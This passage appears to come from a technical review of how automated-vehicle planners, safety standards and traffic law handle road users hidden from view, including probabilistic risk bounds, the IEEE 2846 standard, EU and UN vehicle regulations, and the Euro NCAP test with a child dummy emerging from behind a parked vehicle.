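Measurements in recorded traffic suggest that remembering earlier frames has a moderate benefit. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* counted the places where a road user could be hidden in eight scenes from a Waymo dataset. Increasing the memory from 1 to 20 earlier frames, or about 2 s, removed 18% of the possible places for vehicles and 22% of those for pedestrians. Pedestrians move more slowly, so they are less likely to have entered an area already seen to be free. The reduction for both together ranged from 5% to 35% across scenes.

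These percentages don't translate directly into travel time, because removing one possible vehicle just outside a junction may allow the ego vehicle to go, while removing a hundred farther away may change nothing. The count also includes every place where at least one sampled speed is still possible, so it doesn't show how much memory narrows the range of speeds.

Computing time depends on how much detail the software tracks. The method by Wang, Burger and Stiller took up to 30 ms per time step for one hidden stretch of lane, using simple code on a laptop. Their planner ran 25 times a second, which leaves 40 ms for all computation, so a junction with several hidden lanes would need faster code. Tracking positions alone takes less time because the software only expands and trims outlines on a map. Predicting visibility can take much longer. At the Karlsruhe junction, the planner could choose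 from five paths and 81 accelerations. Without shortcuts, checking 50,000 imaginary vehicles for each combination, now and at ten future steps, would take more than 200 million checks per decision.

*From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) adds a record of earlier views to a planner that weighs the risk from imagined road users. Such a record can therefore also be useful in planners that don't guarantee safety in the worst case.

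## Limiting the probability of a collision instead of the worst case

Memory helps little with the gaps between parked vehicles. A car that must rule out every collision has to crawl past them, even if someone steps out only once a month. Several research groups therefore allow a small chance of a collision and try to keep it low.

Planners for hidden road users make three kinds of promise:

- **No collision under stated assumptions.** The contingency planner by Nyberg and colleagues avoids every hidden vehicle that keeps to the assumed limits. It makes no difference how often such vehicles appear.
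- **A collision probability below a bound.** The designer chooses a tolerance, such as 5%, and the planner keeps the estimated probability below it. This requires a model of how often road users emerge, as well as how they move.
- **Lower expected risk, without a bound.** The planner adds risk to other costs, such as delay, and looks for the cheapest plan. It usually drives more carefully than a planner that ignores hidden areas, but may accept any amount of risk if the delay costs enough.

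### A probabilistic safety certificate

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* aims to limit the probability of unsafe driving. It defines safety as keeping a minimum distance from every pedestrian over a fixed period, which is 10 s in the experiments. $\Psi$ is the probability that the ego vehicle does this, given only what it can observe. The aim is to keep $\Psi$ at or above $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The ego vehicle can estimate $\Psi$ without knowing where the hidden pedestrians are if it has a model of when they emerge.

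The certificate is a condition on how fast this probability may fall. At every time step $k$, of length $\Delta t$, the car must choose a command for which

$$\frac{E[\Psi_{k+1}]-\Psi_k}{\Delta t} \ge -\eta\,\bigl(\Psi_k-(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The left side is the expected change in the probability per second, and $\eta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the probability is well above the threshold, it may fall, but more slowly as it gets closer. If it is below the threshold, its expected change must be positive.

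To see why this works, let $h_k = \Psi_k-(1-\varepsilon)$ be the margin above the threshold. The condition then becomes

$$E[h_{k+1}] \ge (1-\eta\,\Delta t)\,h_k$$

With $\eta = 0.2$ and steps of 0.05 s, the expected margin after each step is at least 99% of the margin before it. A margin that starts at zero or above therefore never becomes negative on average. The theorem averages over all the ways the drive might go, so the probability may still drop below the threshold in an individual drive.

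For a car at position $p$ with speed $v$ and acceleration $u$, the condition is

$$\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial v}\,u + \frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial p}\,v \ge -\eta\,\bigl(\Psi-(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

This is linear in $u$, so a computer can quickly find the permitted acceleration closest to the one the ordinary controller outputs. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, the estimated probability of staying safe is 93%, and the car is travelling at 8 m/s. If each metre forward lowers the probability by 0.005 and each extra 1 m/s lowers it by 0.03, the car has to brake at about 1.5 m/s². Once it is far enough along that each metre forward raises the probability by 0.005, it may accelerate at up to 1.2 m/s². The simulated car also slows on the approach and speeds up after a critical point.

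The theorem requires the condition to hold at every step, but the published algorithm uses the ordinary controller until the estimated probability has fallen to the threshold.

The bound also covers only the next 10 s, not a whole journey. A car that passes 20 places with a 5% chance of a collision at each has a 64% chance of at least one collision.

### Fifty trials per setting

The experiments used the CARLA simulator. A parked truck hid pedestrians who crossed at 1 m/s, about 6 s apart on average. To estimate $\Psi$, the researchers simulated many drives in which the car held its speed until it saw a pedestrian and then braked. They stored the results in a table that the car could look up by position and speed.

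They compared the certificate with five other controllers, running 50 trials for each of five combinations of starting position and speed. The tolerance was 5% or 10%. The table gives averages over the five combinations.

| Controller | Trials without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic certificate | 99.2% | 21.6 s |
| Brakes whenever the estimated risk is above zero | 99.2% | 37.7 s |
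| Always stops at the crossing | 96.0% | 29.9 s |
| OA-MPC, using reachable sets | 89.2% | 33.6 s |
| Constant target speed, braking for visible pedestrians | 80.0% | 17.7 s |
| TransFuser, a trained driving model | 62.6% | 22.6 s |

The certificate was as safe as the most cautious controller and took 43% less time. This is a good result, but the comparison with other planners is weaker than it looks. OA-MPC is supposed to guarantee safety but still had collisions, which the paper attributes to an inaccurate model of the simulated car. The controller that always stops is a simple stand-in for two more sophisticated planners, one of them by Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz. TransFuser had trained on different scenes and slowed down for trees and street lights.

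Fifty trials are also too few to confirm the bound in any one setting. Even with no collisions in 50 trials, the true collision rate could be as high as 6%. Public roads would need much smaller tolerances, which take more trials to confirm. Supporting a tolerance of one in a million for a single position and speed would take about three million simulated drives without a collision.

### How the permitted speed depends on the emergence rate

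A simpler example shows how much depends on the rate at which pedestrians emerge. Suppose the ego vehicle passes a gap between parked vehicles at a constant speed $v$, and people step out at random times at an average rate $\lambda$. As in the Braunschweig formula, $d_O$ is their distance from the vehicle's path and $v_O$ is their speed. The vehicle cannot stop in time, but also won't have passed before they arrive, if somebody appears during a period of length

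$$w(v) = \rho + \frac{v}{2a} - \frac{d_O}{v_O}$$

For small probabilities, the chance of this happening is about $\lambda\,w(v)$. Keeping it below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ gives

$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{d_O}{v_O}-\rho\right) + \frac{2a\,\varepsilon}{\lambda}$$

The first term is the lowest speed in the Braunschweig formula, and the second is the extra speed that the tolerance allows. If people step out very often, the second term disappears and the worst-case limit remains.

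The table uses the Braunschweig values, with people 1 m from the path and a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 per gap. The rates are invented.

| Average time between people stepping out | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | none, until the sensors can see into the gap |
| 12 hours | 3 km/h |
| 18 hours | 13 km/h |
| 24 hours | 23 km/h |
| 30 hours | 33 km/h |
| 40 hours | 50 km/h |

Changing the rate by a little more than a factor of three changes the vehicle's speed from a very slow walking pace to normal city speed. Under the first kind of promise, the rate would not matter, and the vehicle would have to slow almost to a stop every time.

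A planner that only lowers expected risk would choose its speed differently. If it balances travel time against collisions and counts all collisions as equally bad, its best speed in this example is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate at which people step out. If it chooses 50 km/h on a quiet street, it chooses 25 km/h on a street where people step out four times as often, and the chance of a dangerous encounter there is still 2.5 times as high.

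Because the bound limits the risk per passing car, it gives less protection to each person who steps out on a street where few others do. With the same amount of traffic, a person who steps out on a street with one such event every 40 hours is over three times as likely to meet a car that cannot stop in time as a person on a street with one every 12 hours.

### An early threshold on model cars

Well before this certificate, *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections* (McGill, Rosman and colleagues, 2019) used a risk threshold for blind junctions. The method divides each lane into short segments and multiplies the probability that a segment contains a car by the probability that such a car would cause an incident. Incidents include near misses and hard braking as well as collisions. The ego vehicle enters the junction if the sum of these products over all segments is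 below the threshold.

The model sets the probability that a hidden segment contains a car from the arrival rate of traffic, which was 0.05 in the experiments. If the car is too close to stop comfortably, the model counts an incident as certain. Farther away, the probability of an incident falls with distance, which allows for inattentive drivers, and it is zero if the car could not arrive in time. With a threshold of 0.02, a single hidden segment close to the junction is enough to keep the ego vehicle waiting. It then edges forward to see more.

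McGill and colleagues tested this approach with a one-tenth-scale car turning left across a stream of six others. Driving autonomously, the car avoided contact in 77% of 30 trials with the risk model and 75% of 20 trials with a simple rule based on gaps in visible traffic. When a person controlled the speed and the software could override them, the risk model succeeded in 85% of trials and the simple rule in 65%. But in one test with slower traffic, the simple rule succeeded in 80% of trials after the researchers increased its required gap, while the risk model succeeded in 70%.

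The software let the car turn only when it expected at most 0.02 incidents, yet 23% of the autonomous turns ended in contact. A calculated probability limits real collisions only if the traffic model is about right, and the other cars were driving in a loop, so their arrivals may not have fitted the random-arrival model. McGill and colleagues had also chosen the 0.02 threshold so that the car would not wait indefinitely, which is a practical reason but doesn't show that the threshold is safe.

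### Blind crossings between narrow roads

A car that assumes the worst case can never enter some junctions. Narksri (2022) studied this deadlock at Nagoya University in *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles*. Residential streets there often have walls right at their corners. The planner in that work first appeared in *Deadlock-Free Planner for Occluded Intersections Using Estimated Visibility of Hidden Vehicles* (Narksri, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2021).

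From a point $x$ before the corner, in the middle of a road of width $W_e$, the visible distance along a crossing road of width $W_c$ is

$$V(x) = \frac{W_e}{2}\left(1+\frac{W_c}{2x}\right)$$

measured from the centre of the crossing. If both roads are 5 m wide and the sensor is 2 m behind the front bumper, a vehicle waiting with its bumper at the corner can see only 5.6 m. A hidden car at 30 km/h covers that in 0.7 s. The ego vehicle needs 2.5 s to clear the crossing from a standstill, so it would have to see about 21 m. Waiting doesn't improve the view, and it may not move forward.

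Narksri avoids this by calculating what the hidden driver can see. The same formula applies, with $x$ measured from the front bumper instead of the sensor. The bumper is closer to the corner, so other drivers can see the ego vehicle before its sensor can detect them. When the bumper reaches the corner, they can see it from any distance.

The planner then predicts how they will react:

1. A hidden driver approaches at a steady 30 km/h.
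2. After the ego vehicle has been in view for 2.3 s, the driver notices it.
3. If braking at 1.5 m/s² or less is enough to stop before the crossing, the driver yields. Otherwise, the driver slows down a little and goes first.

A driver needs about 42 m to notice the ego vehicle and yield this gently, so the ego vehicle's bumper has to be within 16 cm of the corner for the driver to see it in time. The software represents hidden traffic with many sample vehicles, moves each according to these rules, and gives less weight to those the sensor should now be able to see. The ego vehicle enters when it can clear the crossing before any remaining sample arrives.

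In a simulated crossing of two 5 m wide roads, a planner that assumed a constant speed for hidden cars was still waiting when the run ended after 20 s. The new planner stopped, waited a few seconds until the sample drivers would have yielded, and crossed. When the roads were 15 m wide, the view was good enough that both planners drove identically and crossed without stopping. When Narksri reduced the assumed accuracy of perception to 70%, the vehicle waited slightly longer at the narrow crossing.

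An earlier version of the planner also behaved much like a driving instructor. Using laser scans recorded as the instructor crossed two blind junctions in Nagoya eight times each, it paused at the stop line, crept forward and then accelerated. Without the estimate of what other drivers could see, it never left the stop line.

The assumed reactions have less support than the geometry. Narksri recorded 232 crossings by 18 drivers and found three patterns: driving through at a steady speed, slowing down, and slowing sharply. But Narksri only proposed that drivers switch patterns when they see a waiting vehicle. Two of the four junctions required drivers to stop, which could account for much of the sharp slowing. The simulations didn't test the assumed reactions either, because they contained no independent hidden drivers who might ignore the ego vehicle.

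The planner therefore avoids the deadlock by assuming that no driver is inattentive, and does not limit the probability of hitting one who is. Narksri suggests making the reactions probabilistic, which would allow such a limit. For example, if a car arrives every minute on average and the ego vehicle blocks the crossing for 2.5 s, the chance that a car arrives in that time is about 4%. If one driver in a hundred fails to react, the chance of a conflict is about 1 in 2,400. Whether that is acceptable would depend on how many blind crossings the vehicle makes.

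### Treating risk as a cost

*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* makes only the third kind of promise. Its planner maps the places that visible and hidden road users could occupy and spreads a bell-shaped risk around each of them. This creates a risk field, a surface that is high where the ego vehicle should not go. The planner adds the height of this surface to the penalties for steering, accelerating and falling short of its goal, and chooses the trajectory with the lowest total.

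One advantage is that the planner can still choose the least bad option when every option is bad, whereas a planner that treats hidden areas as forbidden may find no valid path.

In one simulation, a truck hid a motorcycle at a junction. A car that ignored hidden areas detected the motorcycle from 1.6 m away and hit it. With the risk field, the car had already stopped when the motorcycle appeared 5.2 m away. In another simulation, a building hid an approaching car, and the car that ignored hidden areas missed it by 0.2 m.

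The researchers set the weights in the risk field by hand, and these weights are not probabilities. The peak height is 1,300 for a visible object and 110 for a hidden one. A lower value for hidden objects would make the car drive faster, but the method doesn't show how many more collisions that would cause. The top speed in all the simulations was also only 18 km/h.

Trauth, Moller and Betz published a planner in 2023 that compares many possible trajectories and accounts for the likelihood of hidden road users and collisions. Moller and Betz have continued this work, including with the 2025 planner that also retains information from earlier views.

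Newer planners can learn the risk map from data. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (Jia, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines the expected density of traffic with the places where it could hit the ego vehicle. Recorded traffic contains few dangerous encounters with hidden vehicles, so the paper uses a generative model to create more. The model starts with hidden vehicles at random positions and speeds, then steers them toward the ego vehicle while keeping them close to the road and their driving plausible.

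They trained the system on 1,000 scenes from a Waymo dataset and tested it on 100 others:

| Planner | Average shortest time to collision | Moments with less than 3 s to collision | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden areas | 3.6 s | 16.3 | 1.38 |
| Predicts paths of hidden vehicles | 4.3 s | 14.4 | 1.24 |
| Speed limit based on reachability | 4.4 s | 10.6 | 0.30 |
| Learned risk map | 7.7 s | 5.4 | 0.68 |

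The learned map gave the ego vehicle much more time to react, though without the generated encounters the shortest time to collision was only 4.9 s. But the method based on reachability had less than half the risk score, which Jia and colleagues attribute to its low speeds. They don't report travel times, so it is hard to tell how much each planner slowed the vehicle. The planners controlled only the ego vehicle's speed along a recorded path, in what the paper calls an open-loop test.

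Making dangerous encounters more common is a sensible way to train a planner to recognise them. But as a result, the map's values, which run from 0 to 1, do not measure how often a hidden vehicle will really appear.

### Where would the rates come from?

The main objection to probabilistic limits is that emergence rates are poorly known and vary by street and hour. In the earlier example, a gap where one person steps out every 24 hours allows 23 km/h. If that person always comes during the two hours when children travel to and from school, the true rate during those hours is 12 times the average, and so is the chance of a dangerous encounter. The certificate in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* has the same weakness. The paper's car drove differently when the researchers changed how often pedestrians arrived, but they appear to have given the planner the correct arrival pattern each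 time.

One reply is to estimate the rate from what the car can see, as Koç and colleagues do. Their formula uses the density of parked cars and visible pedestrians, and the distances to the nearest parked car, visible pedestrian and crosswalk. On a simulated street with several parked cars and pedestrians, their controller completed 986 of 1,000 drives. A car that ignored hidden areas completed 652 at 30 km/h and 916 at 20 km/h. On a quieter suburban street, the controller had almost no advantage over simply driving at 20 km/h, completing 996 drives compared with 992.

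Koç and colleagues admit that they chose the weights in their formula by rule of thumb. A car can probably use the formula to judge which of two gaps is more dangerous, but limiting the probability of a collision to 1 in 100,000 requires an accurate estimate.

A designer could instead use a pessimistic rate, such as the highest plausible one for any hour of the day. The bound holds as long as the true rate is no higher. This is the most defensible reply, but it loses much of the speed gained. If the best estimate in the example is one person every 40 hours and the designer allows for a threefold error, the permitted speed falls from 50 km/h to about 5 km/h.

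Measuring the rate is slow. To show with 95% confidence that people step out of a gap less than once every 40 hours, an observer must watch it for 120 hours without seeing anyone do so. A fixed camera could do this in five days. Passing cars that each see into the gap for 2 s would need 216,000 passes. To measure the rate for one particular hour of the day, even the camera would need 120 days. Combining data from similar streets would be much faster, but it would miss whatever makes one of them unusual.

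Worst-case methods don't entirely avoid the problem either. The pedestrian speeds assumed in the Braunschweig example and in Koschi and Althoff's default limits are too low to cover a running child. An engineer can justify these speeds only by arguing that children seldom run out in front of cars, which is also an unquantified claim about an emergence rate.

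## What standards and traffic law require toward unseen road users

All the methods so far depend on numbers their designers chose, such as how fast a hidden child runs, how hard a hidden driver brakes, and how often somebody steps out. Human drivers have to make the same assumptions, and traffic law has long limited which ones they may rely on. Standards bodies and regulators are now trying to set similar limits for automated vehicles, mostly without giving numbers.

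### Stopping within the distance one can see

Section 3 of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see. On roads so narrow that oncoming traffic could be in danger, they must be able to stop within half that stretch. With a response time of 1 s and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², a driver who can see 50 m ahead may go about 71 km/h on a wide road and 46 km/h on a narrow one.

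Under rule 126 of Britain's Highway Code, drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. Ignoring this advice is not an offence in itself, but a court may take it into account. In the United States, the duty varies by state. Ohio and Michigan require drivers to be able to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead", while California forbids any speed that is unreasonable for the conditions, including visibility.

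These rules work well for bends and crests, where the danger is a stationary vehicle in the driver's own lane. They also make it a problem to assume a minimum speed for hidden traffic. A driver who chose a speed by assuming that hidden vehicles are travelling at 87 km/h or more, as in Intel's motorway example, would break the German rule.

The duty to be able to stop within the distance a driver can see does much less to protect a child between parked cars. A driver passing a row of vans on a straight street may see 200 m of empty lane and can stop within that distance from any normal speed. Ohio's Supreme Court made the limitation explicit in *Pond v. Leslein* (1995). A driver violates the state's rule only by hitting something that was ahead in the driver's path, was reasonably discernible and did not appear suddenly, which excludes a person who steps out from behind a van.

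The law on following distances is closer to RSS. Section 4 of the StVO generally requires enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly, which is also the purpose of the basic RSS formula. The Highway Code's "safe rule" is stricter. It is never to get closer than the full stopping distance, which would protect a driver if the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a stopped car. At 30 m/s that distance is 105 m with the values used earlier, compared with 49 m under RSS. But the code also accepts a two-second gap on fast roads, or 60 m at that speed, apparently because the full distance is impractical, which is also Mobileye's view.

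### Trusting adults but not children

German law also has a principle of trust, under which a driver who follows the rules may usually rely on others to follow them too. As Graubohm and colleagues explain, drivers do not have to assume that people on the pavement will suddenly run into the road. However, the principle covers only adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement. The StVO requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake to exclude any danger to children, elderly people and people who need help.

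It is hard to say how this duty applies to a child nobody has seen. If drivers had to exclude any danger to a child who might be behind any van, they would have to keep to something like the Braunschweig speed limit, which hardly anybody does. If the duty applied only to children in view, it would not protect hidden ones. The British advice is a compromise that names particular places where drivers should slow down. Rule 206 of the Highway Code recommends driving slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans, because children may run out. An automated vehicle could follow this fairly easily, since it can recognise an ice cream van or a school even when it can't see the child.

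The two legal ideas bear on different assumptions in RSS:

| RSS assumption | Duty to stop within the visible distance | German principle of trust |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden car keeps below a speed cap | Neither supports nor contradicts it, since the duty limits only the driver's own speed | Supports it, if the cap is near the legal limit |
| A hidden vehicle is moving at some minimum speed | Contradicts it | Gives little support, since a vehicle can be stationary without breaking a rule |
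| A leader would have braked for a stopped car | Contradicts it if applied strictly | Supports it |
| A hidden pedestrian will not cut in | Usually does not apply, because the lane itself is visible | Supports it for adults, contradicts it for children |

The last row is where RSS has the least legal support, because Definition 24 makes no exception for children.

### IEEE 2846 and foreseeable behaviour

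IEEE (2022) published the first standard devoted to assumptions about other road users, *IEEE 2846-2022*, in April 2022, and it is still active. The standard lists the minimum set of these assumptions that developers must consider when they build a safety model, whether RSS or another.

In an overview of the final draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition sets no minimum rate. A large enough fleet will eventually record a child sprinting out from behind a van, and the rate of such events is then measurable, however low it is. Taken literally, the standard would make more behaviour foreseeable each year as companies collect more data. The word "credible" presumably prevents this, but it leaves developers to decide which rates are credible.

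The assumptions concern how other road users move. For pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles, developers have to set limits on the following quantities where they are relevant to the situation:

- speed, acceleration and braking, both along the road and across it;
- how quickly the road user can change direction;
- response time.

Most of these resemble RSS parameters. The developer assumes a maximum braking rate for a vehicle in front, and a minimum braking rate and a maximum response time for one behind. The standard gives each limit a symbol, such as $\beta^{\text{lon}}_{\max}$ for the maximum braking rate along the road, but sets no values.

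One of the seven initial scenarios covers hidden road users. The ego vehicle approaches an intersection while a building, tree, hill, sharp curve, bus or other vehicle temporarily blocks its view. The sample assumptions for this scenario limit braking, acceleration and changes of direction. They omit speed, which matters most at a blind junction, although the accompanying diagram marks it as relevant. A warning that others may violate the right of way appears in the description of the scenario with visible traffic, but not in this one.

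A child who emerges between parked cars away from a junction fits none of the seven scenarios very well. The pedestrian scenario covers someone already on the road at or near a crosswalk, or entering one. IEEE (2024) reported that an amendment with more scenarios and types of road user was nearly complete, and IEEE has since approved it as 2846a-2025. As of October 2026, the working group had no further projects under way.

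The overview also includes pedestrian speeds from a review of 30 technical documents. The table applies the Braunschweig formula to some of these speeds to show how much the result depends on which published figure a developer chooses. It assumes a hidden person 3 m from the ego vehicle's path, a response time of 1 s and braking of 6.5 m/s².

| Published pedestrian speed | Lowest speed the ego vehicle must slow to |
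|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, average at a crosswalk without signals | 47 km/h |
| 1.8 m/s, average of jaywalkers at intersections | 31 km/h |
| 1.93 m/s, average at another crosswalk | 26 km/h |
| 4.6 m/s, fastest jaywalker in the same study as the 1.8 m/s average | almost a standstill |
| 12.4 m/s, fastest runner in the review | almost a standstill |

The last figure is close to the top speed of the fastest sprinter ever, so a developer can reasonably exclude it. Choosing between 1.5 and 4.6 m/s is harder because both speeds come from real people crossing streets. One developer could use the lower speed and another the higher, and both could claim to follow the standard.

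IEEE's overview describes the standard as the only one that provides a framework for acceptable risk. That seems generous, because a framework without values or pass/fail criteria can't establish that the resulting risk is acceptable. It does make developers disclose their assumptions, which Graubohm and colleagues wanted from Mobileye. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, recommends ways to find suitable values. The working group's page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, warns that complying with those recommendations does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

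The overview also lists, for information only, features that a good safety model might have. These include defining proper responses, a term from RSS, and considering human violations of traffic rules. RSS considers such violations for road users in view, but Definition 25 lets the ego vehicle assume that its leader has not violated any traffic rules with respect to a hidden vehicle.

### The European rule that a car must lose 20 km/h

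The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless vehicles that operate in a defined area, travel along a fixed route or park themselves. Annex II requires these vehicles to anticipate and minimise risk when a critical situation could become imminent, such as when a pedestrian or cyclist is obstructed from view. It doesn't specify how much a vehicle should slow down.

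Under Annex III, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in town or on rural roads must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h or an unobstructed cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. If something obstructed its view of them, the vehicle may hit them but must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

Graubohm and colleagues object that this is sometimes physically impossible, because the time to react and brake can be arbitrarily short. The regulation's own values for emergency braking support them. It assumes that a vehicle takes 0.1 s to start braking and another 0.3 s to reach its full deceleration of 6 m/s². If the deceleration builds up evenly, this is equivalent to a delay of 0.25 s followed by full braking, so the time needed to lose 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) is

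$$0.25 + \frac{5.6}{6} \approx 1.2\ \text{s}$$

The pedestrian in the Braunschweig example reaches the vehicle's path 0.6 s after coming into view. If a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h is also 0.6 s away when the pedestrian appears, it slows only to about 42 km/h before impact, even if it recognises the pedestrian instantly. If recognition takes 0.4 s, the vehicle hits the pedestrian before its brakes have any real effect.

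A defender of the rule could reply that the vehicle doesn't have to travel at 50 km/h. If recognition were instant, it could stop for this pedestrian from about 15 km/h, leaving no impact to mitigate. Together with the requirement to anticipate, the rule might simply mean that vehicles must pass parked vans slowly. This reading is coherent, but if recognition takes 0.4 s, the safe speed beside the van falls almost to zero. The 20 km/h rule also sets no maximum speed for the hidden pedestrian, unlike the rule for visible ones. Under this reading, the regulation would require the worst-case driving that Mobileye rejected and that Graubohm and colleagues consider unsuitable for traffic.

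The rule also has an odd effect at low speeds. A vehicle that slows from 60 to 40 km/h before hitting a child complies, but one that had already slowed to 19 km/h and hits the child at 2 km/h does not, because it has lost only 17 km/h. The regulation may allow for such cases, since a manufacturer can depart from its parameters if it documents its own assumptions, shows that they involve no unreasonable risk and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

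A separate provision covers road users who cut in, as well as pedestrians who may start to cross. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other party enters its lane, is above

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v$ is the relative speed, $\beta$ is the deceleration of 6 m/s², $\rho$ is the delay of 0.1 s and $\tau$ is the build-up time of 0.3 s. The threshold is 0.94 s at 30 km/h and 1.41 s at 50 km/h, or about 8 m and 20 m of travel. If a person steps out 12 m ahead, the vehicle must therefore avoid them at 30 km/h but is excused at 50 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues point out that the threshold rises with the vehicle's speed, so a vehicle that drives faster has to avoid fewer collisions.

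The provision applies only if the other party was visible for at least 0.72 s before cutting in. A pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.15 m in that time, and a child running at 10 km/h covers 2 m. Many people who emerge from behind a van parked right beside the lane would not be visible that long.

For blind junctions, the EU's assumptions about other drivers are more cautious than Intel's. When the ego vehicle turns or crosses, the regulation allows for drivers with priority who take 1.5 s to react and brake at no more than 3 m/s². Such a driver needs 53 m to stop from 50 km/h, and 23 m from the 8 m/s that Intel assumed in its OSCAR scenario, compared with 10.5 m under Intel's assumptions. The regulation does not cap the assumed speed of a car that the ego vehicle can't see, so the manufacturer still has to choose that speed, as it does under RSS.

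Safety groups criticised the low pedestrian speed before the regulation took effect. In a *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and two other organisations called it a logical error to use an average as a maximum, because this leaves the half of the population who walk faster unprotected. They proposed the 95th percentile, the speed that only one person in twenty exceeds, but the Commission kept 5 km/h.

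The regulation also addresses residual risk, suggesting one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target for bringing such vehicles to market. That is a tenth of the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave for human driving, one per million hours. The target covers deaths from all causes and sets no separate limit on those involving someone stepping out from behind a van.

### Stricter rules for car parks

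The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the regulation but left the 20 km/h rule in place for ordinary driving. It adds requirements for vehicles that park themselves, and in return removes a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. These vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h. They must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their way in the direction of driving, rather than merely slow down.

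The tests include moving objects that emerge from behind an obstruction. They also use the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place it behind a curve, for example, or just beyond a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the size of this object. This is a weak point because a system that can't detect a crawling toddler might be tested with something larger. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for more scenarios.

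This is close to a worst-case assumption in law, and it is sensible in a car park because someone who has already got out loses little if the car drives very slowly past the other parked vehicles.

### What would a competent and careful driver do?

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations voted for identical requirements for self-driving cars under two treaties, AFP reported in The Korea Herald (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The requirements become UN Regulation 185 under a 1958 agreement, and countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals. They become Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

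Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation needs national legislation, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains for Canada.

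Both require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety cases, audits of safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria. Published summaries mention no specific distance or speed for areas with limited visibility, so the main protection for hidden road users is the comparison with a human driver.

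That comparison is much less clear for hidden road users than for visible ones. Competent drivers brake when they see a pedestrian, and engineers can measure how quickly. But most drivers hardly slow down beside a row of vans that could hide one, even on narrow streets. An automated vehicle could drive past the vans at 40 km/h if "competent and careful" describes what good drivers usually do, but it might have to drive very slowly if the phrase describes a driver who fully meets the German duty toward children.

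The accompanying guidance probably won't settle this. A British proposal from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers compare the vehicle with either a model of a reference driver or descriptions of good behaviour. A later draft, *Competent and careful driver*, adds that neither approach is presumed better. The choice could matter a great deal, because a reference driver who differs from the vehicle only in reaction time would also be travelling at 40 km/h when the child appears, and the comparison would not show whether either should have slowed down. A description of good behaviour could include slowing down near places where children are likely.

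Another proposal, *Proposal to add children and animals*, would name children as an example of safety-relevant objects because they cannot be relied on to respond predictably to traffic rules or a vehicle's signals. German law excludes children from the principle of trust for the same reason. The final version of the guidance went to the forum's November 2026 session, and GlobalAutoRegs lists work on a second phase of amendments from 2026 onward, so more specific requirements could still follow.

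### The child in the Euro NCAP test

The consumer test programme Euro NCAP has a standard test for almost the same situation as Mobileye's example. The EU regulation allows manufacturers to use Euro NCAP scenarios as guidance when showing that a vehicle meets the regulation's requirements for crossing pedestrians, including those hidden from view.

In the test, called CPNC-50, a child-sized dummy emerges from behind a large parked vehicle at 5 km/h while the car approaches at a set speed. The "50" means that, without braking, the middle of the car's front would hit the dummy. Testers repeat the run at different speeds, and the result depends on how well automatic emergency braking prevents the collision. The test therefore measures how soon after the exposure time the system recognises the child and how hard it brakes.

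The test's geometry makes it fairly easy for the car to stop in time. If the obstruction is 1 m from the side of a car 2 m wide, the dummy needs 1.4 s to reach the middle of the car's front. With 0.4 s for recognition and the EU's braking values, a car can stop in time from about 34 km/h. A child running at 10 km/h reaches the near corner of the car in 0.36 s, before the system has recognised them. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that little can be inferred from the results about open traffic, since even young children can run at twice the dummy's speed. Petersson and colleagues also report that emergency braking performs worse as test surroundings become more realistic, and that crash data show only a limited benefit for pedestrians.

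The test gives no credit for slowing down beforehand. This makes sense for emergency braking, which leaves the choice of speed to the driver, but an automated vehicle chooses its own speed. A cautious one may also be difficult to test, because if it slows down for the parked vehicle, the dummy crosses before the car arrives and there is no collision to avoid. Graubohm and colleagues note that testers would have to time the dummy to the car's actual speed. Testers could then also record the car's speed when the dummy first comes into view, which the Braunschweig formula limits but which is not part of the current score.

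## The Santa Monica collision of January 2026

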